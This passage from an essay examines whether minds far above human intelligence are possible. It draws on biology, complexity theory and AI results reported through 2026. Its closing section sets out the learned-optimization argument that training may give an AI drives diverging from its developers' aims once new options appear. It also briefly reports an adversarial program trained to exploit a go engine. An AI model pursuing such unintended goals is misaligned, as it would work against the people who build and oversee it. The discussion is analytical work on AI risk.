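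The ratios in the table are easy to misread as overall speed advantages. Signals travel more than a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, but a computer could do a brain's work in a millionth of the time only if it also performed a million times as many operations per second. A chip also does much less computation in one cycle than a neuron does in one firing, since simulating one neuron in detail can take 10 billion operations per second of activity.

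A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, but its chips seem to do less computing per watt than a brain does. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses up to 700 watts to perform about 10^15 operations per second, which was Cotra's estimate for one brain. On those figures, the data centre could power at most about 140,000 brains' worth of computing. That is still far more than one brain, but Cotra's estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

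Biologists have good reasons to think that evolution could not have taken brains much further. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. A larger brain needs longer connections, which delay its signals. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry the signals, would reduce the delay, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. At that rate, signals ten times as fast would need axons roughly a hundred times as wide.

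Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but they would be unreliable. Axons carry signals using ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A wide axon has so many channels that a few random openings make no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single random opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

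Primates partly avoid these trade-offs because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain. But the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that evolution has little room left to improve those circuits. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from larger or denser brains rather than a hard limit.

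If this is right, brains made of neurons cannot be much more intelligent than human brains. Chips have their own trade-offs between size, energy and noise, but engineers, unlike evolution, can start again with a different technology. The biological evidence therefore helps the case for room above human intelligence, because it explains why evolved intelligence might stop near the human level even if much better minds are possible.

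### The first species to build a civilisation

A different argument for room above human intelligence concerns the timing of civilisation. Suppose a species needs some minimum intelligence to build a civilisation, and evolution approaches this minimum gradually from below. The first species to reach it will be only slightly above it. Culture changes much faster than genes, so this species will have cities and computers long before evolution can make it much more intelligent. Its members will be the most intelligent animals on their planet, however much room there is above them.

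According to Chalmers's reply to his critics, even the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who saw little reason to think AI++ possible, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close. The minimum depends on what farming, writing and government require, and the maximum depends on physics and computation, so there is no obvious reason for them to coincide.

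However, the argument doesn't show how far apart they are. Humans may also be well above the minimum. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If their ancestors were already intelligent enough to farm, something else delayed it, perhaps the climate or the slow growth of culture.

Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, starts from similar facts but appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that once language and shared ideas let thousands of unrelated people cooperate, natural selection stops and can no longer make them smarter. He infers that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of around 100. Selection probably doesn't stop completely, since people with different genes still have different numbers of children. Even if it did, this would limit only minds that evolve naturally and would not prevent engineers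 from building smarter ones.

### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of mind than ours to build. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on LessWrong, traces the idea to his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he claims that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. An AI would be one too, so it would not differ in kind from a person.

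In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that a brain can run any computable program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people could remove those limits by adding the same technology that machines use. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some beings could understand things that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch answers that any special hardware such beings had would itself be a computer, so people could add that to their brains too.

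If Deutsch is right, humans have already reached the ceiling on what a mind can understand in principle. But the exceptions for speed and memory are very large. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilisation. The ant might succeed, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Deutsch could fairly object that people know how to use notebooks and ants do not. But Kelly's point about universal computers also applies to explanations, because nobody lives long enough to work through one that takes a thousand years.

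Patel asked whether the theory applies to everyone, since more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level on a literacy survey and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, except in cases such as brain damage, these people differ from physicists only in their mental software, their acquired ideas and interests, and could learn quantum computing if those changed. But if two people with the same universal hardware can differ so much in what they achieve, a person and an AI could too.

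Patel also doubted that people could expand their brains so easily. Chalmers expects brain enhancement to help at first, until the slowness of the biological parts limits it. If enhancement did work, the enhanced people would be more intelligent than anyone today, and Chalmers would count those with artificial components as AI+. Deutsch's argument about upgrades therefore concerns who would have superhuman abilities and doesn't rule out such abilities.

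### What speed and numbers would be worth

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so in his view a program doesn't become more intelligent when it moves to a faster chip. One way to tell them apart is to give the slower mind more time and see whether it reaches the same answer. If it never would, the other mind thinks better, rather than just faster. Memory is harder to classify, because a person can store any number of facts on paper but may never notice a connection between two of them without having both in mind at once.

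Speed alone could still matter a great deal. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. This is an extreme case, since five years contain about 160 million seconds. But even at ten times human speed, 100,000 copies of one good researcher would do a million years of research every year.

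Copies of one researcher would probably accomplish less than a million separate researchers could in a year each. Because the copies share the same structure, they would also share any blind spots the original had, and some steps in a project have to wait for others. AISafety.info expects the shared structure to help copies coordinate better than people, which is plausible. A group like this might still outperform a large organisation in most work that people know how to do. If so, it would come close to ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, even though a human could have had every one of its thoughts.

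### Would a superintelligence be a free lunch?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that nobody could build a mind that is superior in every way. He compares it to an organism that tolerates heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any other bacterium, and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism could not exist, because the features that suit an organism to one environment make it worse in others. Hoel thinks minds face the same trade-offs. He relies on a looser principle from evolution and engineering rather than on the no-free-lunch theorem itself. A generalist might do reasonably well at many things, but specialists would beat it at each of them.

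Hoel first published the essay in 2017. He cited research by Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a set of computer games. He later added that single systems had become good at many tasks and that he expected human-level general AI in his lifetime. But he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

One of his readers replied that the principle does not prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the boundary of what is possible, where a system has no more waste to remove, and humans could be a long way from that boundary. The reader also compared intelligence with speed, since many machines travel much faster than people even though nothing can travel faster than light. An AI could reorganise itself for each task, or give up skills that people needed for hunting to gain others.

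Hoel's example therefore counts against the possibility of a mind that is best at everything, but superintelligence requires only being far better than humans at nearly all tasks of interest. To show that the ceiling is near the human level, he would have to show that humans are already close to the boundary of what is possible. Research on axons and ion channels suggests this may be true of a 20-watt brain made of neurons, but not of a data centre.

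### Do the gains run out?

Improvements could also shrink as minds get better. Suppose the first generation of improved AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, the next improves on that by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising, but it would level off at about 21 per cent above that of the original makers.

McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, raised this problem and added that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the extension premise needs only a small, finite extension, enough to get past the best human. Going much further depends on his amplification premise, which he supports with his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he mentions that Turing designed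 a computer while most people designed nothing of importance, even though, he suggests, Turing's abilities differed only a little from an average person's.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems. Chalmers himself reports a parody that a teacher suggested to him, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, setting off an explosion of teaching. Nobody expects such an explosion, perhaps partly because teachers can't rebuild their pupils' brains, whereas AI designers can rebuild an AI. But the parody shows that getting better at a skill need not make someone proportionately better at passing it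 on.

In the published version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more, because their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Replacing human researchers with AI would not bring back the easy discoveries.

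*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a similar argument about AI design by the writer Ramez Naam. In one version, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. The table shows what would happen next if each machine could do design work in proportion to its intelligence and the available computing power stayed the same.

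| How the difficulty of design grows with intelligence | Team, then successive machines | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | No limit |
| With the square | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| Exponentially | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam is right that there is no runaway growth in the last two cases, but the process still ends at three or four times the ability of the whole team that built the first machine, which would be far beyond any individual. The result depends on the first step, because if the team could build only a machine half as capable as itself, later machines would be worse still.

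Thorstad's most striking evidence is a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. However, whether gains are linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale for chess, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty with intelligence, since a measure on which growth is explosive can always be rescaled so that it is not.

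Thorstad objects to the expectation that intelligence will grow very rapidly for a long time. He doesn't claim that minds far above the human level are physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objection therefore weakens the case for a sudden intelligence explosion much more than the case that there is room above human intelligence.

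### Problems that are hard for every mind

Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and each additional city multiplies that number by at least 20. If one computer can check every route through 20 cities in an hour, a computer a million times as fast can manage 24 cities in that time, but not 25. Critics have concluded that a superintelligence would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and so would have only a slight advantage in the world.

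*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that people rarely need a perfect solution to the hardest version of a problem. By 2007, computer scientists had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. AlphaFold makes useful predictions about protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a problem that grows exponentially harder. Computers beat everyone at chess and go, which are also hard in this technical sense. Complexity limits what speed can achieve, but it leaves plenty of room for a mind that finds better methods, because these can avoid much of the search.

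McDermott made a more formal version of the objection. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which means that for some problems, checking a solution is easy but no method of finding one is fast in every case. McDermott argued that there would then be no extendible method, but his definition of such a method required improved programs to quickly solve every problem of a given size in a hard class, which humans cannot do either. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out, robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as these were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

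Chaos is a harder limit to overcome. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they spoil any prediction. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster was. On tasks like this, the best possible performance may be fairly close to what people already achieve with good instruments and computers. But a mind can often control what it cannot predict by responding to events as they happen, as a buzzard does when it twists its wings in a gust of wind.

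Experiments also take time. Thorstad observes that if only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. A research project that spends a tenth of its time waiting for results could therefore run at most ten times faster, even if the thinking took no time. Building new factories and power stations causes similar delays. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) concludes that the case for expecting a superintelligence that can solve humanity's major problems soon is too weak to justify taking substantial risks to build one.

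A better mind could spend less time waiting for experimental results by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, so a machine could move ahead of people there almost as fast as it could think. It would have a much smaller advantage in finding out whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at seventy.

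## What do the AI systems built so far show?

Turing, Good and Moravec made their arguments about machines that nobody had built. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been working on for more than 160 years, so people can now check parts of the view against results. Each of the four claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What that would leave open |
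|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | An ordinary computer behaves intelligently | Whether brains work in a similar way |
| Generality | One system does well at many unlike tasks, including some its developers did not prepare it for | How much further its range could extend |
| Engineering | People build a system that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks of interest | Whether they could do it without human examples |
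| Headroom | A system does better than the best humans | Whether the same is possible at other tasks |

The mechanism claim is the easiest to support, because everything an AI system does is computation on ordinary chips. Maudlin would answer that such a system might be something like a giant table of stored replies. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because their answers are not yet known and so cannot have been stored in advance.

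### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tackled roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. The model therefore made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems, all of them previously unsolved. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three because of errors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

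The most famous result came six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that these all lie on the line down the middle. In August, Howlett had explained in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from the edges of the strip.

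Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
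2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not one that merely looks like it. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code's main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

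It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, an operation from advanced number theory. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

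The case therefore shows what a very good mathematician and an AI system can do together. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, though on less famous problems. The proof also does not show that the hypothesis was beyond human reach. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without using AI, although he says it is far from ready.

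In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding they can share, and that a formal proof nobody can follow does not. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics. It doesn't cast doubt on whether the machine found a correct argument, which is what matters for the mechanism claim. But explaining a result is also an intellectual task, and the systems' record on it is mixed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), and Alpöge himself expects others to simplify it massively. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked the October proof.

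Hardly anyone expected progress this fast. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that this was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, and that the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that they carry over only to abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Results in mathematics alone cannot show which view is right, because computers can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other field.

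### Freelance projects and unfamiliar puzzles

Paid work is a messier test. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video production, game design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, gives a figure of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 per cent.

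Even the best of these systems fails on most of the projects, but each project compares it with a different professional. An architect who can draw up a house probably can't also animate an advertisement and program a game, so a single freelancer who attempted all 240 projects would probably fail most of them too. The result is fairly strong evidence for the generality claim. It supports the engineering claim less strongly, because each project comes with a complete brief. A job in which the client keeps changing the specification for six months would test other abilities. The index provides little evidence about headroom, because work that matches the freelancer's counts the same as work that is far better.

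Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure more directly the ability to learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "extend every line until it hits a wall", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. Chollet's team released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the leading models at first scored only a few per cent on it. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached about 85 per cent.

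ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they lose marks for taking more moves than people need. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent at the launch. Launch scores go out of date quickly, as the earlier two tests show, but models that had learned to pick up unfamiliar rules in general should not have fallen almost to zero on a new kind of puzzle. Each recovery may be due partly to wider ability and partly to developers knowing what to practise for, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

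### Is the intelligence borrowed?

The main objection to this evidence is that the systems learned from people. A language model begins by learning to predict a huge amount of human writing, so its developers may only have found a way to copy intelligence that already existed, as a printing press copies a book without being able to write one.

The objection does not weaken the mechanism claim, since a copy that runs on a chip is still a mechanism. It qualifies the engineering claim, because copying a skill may be much easier than producing it from nothing. Of the four claims, it would weaken the headroom claim most, because a system that copies has no obvious way to surpass what it copies.

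A program that learned without human examples is the natural test. AlphaZero, which David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and go from the rules alone. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself:

1. A network looks at the position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
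2. A search uses these numbers to look ahead along the most promising lines. It usually finds better moves than the network does on its own.
3. AlphaZero plays the moves the search prefers until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

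After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. Its training data included nothing people had learned from centuries of studying chess.

AlphaZero shows that a machine can pass the human level at a task without learning from human experts. It is less clear how far this extends, because chess has exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games in a day. AlphaZero also needed a separately trained network for each game, so it was not general even across board games. Programs trained in this way can also have surprising weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source go program that learns in a similar way to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than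 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

Language models now get some of the same kind of practice. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it try each one many times, and adjust it to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone had raised one model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, with no worked solutions to imitate at that stage. But the model had already learned from human text. Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues found that several models, given enough attempts per problem, solved more problems before such training than after it. For those models, at least, the training mainly made them more reliable at finding solutions they could already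 find occasionally.

That finding supports the objection less than it seems to. If a model produces a correct argument once in 200 attempts, and nobody had written that argument down before, it is hard to call the argument borrowed. The results of October and November 2026 make this clearer. Like the work of human mathematicians, Claude's part in the Riemann proof drew on a great deal of existing human mathematics, including Stepanov's, but no earlier text contained the proof.

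The objection correctly identifies a gap in the evidence. AlphaZero learned without human examples but could only play board games. The models that prove theorems, write code and complete freelance projects all started from human text. Nobody has shown that engineers could produce a broad intelligence from scratch, as evolution did, so the success of language models supports the evolutionary argument only indirectly. It is good evidence, however, that people can use their civilisation's writings to build machines that go beyond those writings in some fields.

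### Do different networks represent the world in the same way?

If intelligence is a general process, separately built systems might end up organising what they know in similar ways. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, suggests that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

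To test this, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was greater for better language models, although these had not been trained on pictures. The highest overlap was about 16 per cent, which is roughly sixteen times what chance would give but means that most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

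Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated the representations of one text model into those of another without any matching examples, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. But text models learn from similar text, which could explain what they share. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that some of the usual measures of agreement rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, agreement about the overall arrangement of items mostly disappeared, while agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with millions of items instead of a thousand, and agreement fell sharply, though it survived for broad categories. In a small collection, two networks agree if both put one dog next to another, but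 in a large one they have to agree about which of many thousands of dogs are most alike.

Joséphine Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision network that differed in size, amount of training and kind of image, then compared them with human brain activity. The large networks trained on the most photographs of everyday human surroundings predicted that activity best. Networks trained on satellite or microscope images did less well, which suggests that part of the resemblance comes from shared experience rather than from any universal way of seeing. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such prediction scores can mislead. In one widely used set of brain recordings, sentence length and word position accounted for much of the apparent match with language models.

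AlphaZero learned chess without any human games to study. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could read many human chess concepts from its network, such as whether a side has more valuable pieces or threatens checkmate. They were looking only for human concepts, so they would have missed any others. Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for ideas that do not appear in human games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding the right move in similar positions. AlphaZero had therefore rediscovered some of what people know about chess and also found ideas that were new to them.

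The evidence so far supports modest convergence, in which capable systems tend to pick out the same broad categories but differ in the detail. Strong convergence would be evidence that the structure of a problem shapes the mind that solves it, whatever that mind is made of, and would support the claim that intelligence is a general computational process. Even complete agreement would not show that two systems have the same abilities. For example, two people can sort a pile of X-rays the same way when only one of them knows how to treat the patients.

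### Superb at some things, poor at others

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the whole range of a system's abilities. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

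| Ability (maximum 10 per cent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Both models are now old, so their totals are less useful than the profile of their scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing what it learned from recent experience, a combination that would be very unusual in a healthy person. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 per cent for mathematics as one that could do calculus, so the total can measure how far a system falls short of people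 but not how far it exceeds them.

The unevenness continued in 2026. In the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best published result on the Remote Labor Index still fell below a professional standard on nearly 59 per cent of ordinary freelance projects. Claude also judged its own field's prospects poorly. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". It had not considered that someone might be asking because the proof had already appeared. Human forecasters also did badly, so Claude's low estimate reveals less about its judgement than its unjustified confidence does.

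Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" describes this record well. Machines surpassed the best humans at some tasks before they reached an ordinary adult's level at others. The evidence that AI can exceed the human level is therefore strong in a few fields and missing in many. Each further field needs its own argument, and the best predictor so far of where AI will surpass humans seems to be whether a computer can check the answers.

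### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in February 2026 that there was already enough evidence to call some current language models generally intelligent. They use a common informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans are a clear case, and they conclude that some current language models are too. They also argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models have provided. Much of their comment answers objections, and the readers who replied at Daily Nous, several of them philosophers, mostly criticised those answers.

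One objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, because people would count an alien that communicated only by radio as intelligent. Daniel Story pointed out that their own definition takes humans as the standard. Humans control bodies, so the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent by that definition. This inconsistency is real, but Chen and colleagues could fix it by limiting the definition to tasks that do not involve movement, as Hendrycks and colleagues do by leaving motor skills out of their tests.

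Another objection is that current models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues agree, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner replied that this hardly engages with the objection. On a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals when a situation calls for them, and pursue those goals flexibly. An oracle that never did these things might lack something essential. Much depends on what one wants the word "intelligent" for. A client who needs a building designed may not care who set the goal, but a system that cannot notice when the brief makes no sense will do the job worse.

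The dispute about mistakes depends more on evidence. Chen and colleagues say that models' "hallucinations", their confident false statements, do not disqualify them, because humans have false memories and illusions too. Elisa Freschi answered that the models make completely different kinds of mistake from people. Another reader added that a professor can usually tell you where their knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy defended the models by comparing them to patients with neurological conditions, who may be generally intelligent even though they cannot form new memories. The comparison fits GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. But it also implies that the models have a serious deficit, which matters a lot to anyone who hopes to rely on them for a job lasting months.

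Freschi also pointed out that a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The difference matters in practice because a slow learner can look as capable as a fast one until the task changes, as the low launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed a month after the comment appeared.

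## What does the argument leave open about engineered minds?

Even if the evolutionary argument shows that people can build machines at least as intelligent as themselves, a critic can object that it proves too little, because humans are an existence proof of only one kind of mind. We need a further premise for each prediction about which minds engineers will build, how those minds will work, when they will arrive, what they will pursue or whether they will be dangerous.

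### From a possible mind to an actual one

Evolution kept whatever helped animals leave descendants, whereas companies build what they expect customers to pay for. That could be a single system with the whole human range of abilities, or thousands of narrow tools. Anyone who predicts the single system has to assume that broad ability is worth its extra cost, or that it is a by-product of training for something else. Language models support the second assumption, since developers trained them to predict text and got systems that could also write programs, but that evidence comes from AI rather than from evolution.

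Humans also combine intelligence with lasting memory, a single body, emotions and a strong interest in staying alive. Evolution shows that these features can occur together, but we can predict that an intelligent machine will have the others only if we also assume that intelligence requires them. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which suggests that these features can also occur separately.

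We also can't tell from evolution when engineers could build such minds. Evolution took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, but nobody knows how to convert this into years of engineering. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed, based on comparisons with biology, ranged from 10^28 to 10^41 operations. Even with a precise figure, she would have needed forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms to get a date.

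Whether an engineered mind would be dangerous depends largely on what it pursues. Some people think evolution does provide evidence on this question, though of a different kind.

### Why training may produce unintended goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that when a training process searches for a network that scores well on some objective, the resulting network might pursue an objective of its own, which could differ from the first. Their example was natural selection, which favors reproductive success but produced humans, who often pursue other goals.

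Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to illustrate the idea in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, so squirrels today hoard nuts compulsively, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed them later. A squirrel would need a far more sophisticated brain to understand winter and plan for it, and its ancestors had to survive long before such a brain could evolve. The taste for sugar that led our ancestors to nutritious food now leads people to eat junk food.

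The argument about AI has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. It produced drives that had this result at the time, such as a desire for sex, rather than a desire to spread genes.
3. When people invented contraception, they could satisfy the drive without the result, and many chose to.
4. Training an AI likewise favours whatever produces high scores, whether or not the AI wants what its developers want.
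5. A trained AI may therefore have drives that produced high scores in training but lead to something else once it has new options.

The post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. But the five steps need only a comparison between selection and a loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors in training, and the post accepts that the argument can be restated that way.

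Another objection is that many people want children, and that with more than eight billion people alive, human genes have never had so many copies. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids* by imagining a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and protects the child from every disease. They expect most parents would eventually accept it if it were safe, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. They add that birth rates have fallen in every region of the world since 1950, and that sperm banks pay donors rather than charging them.

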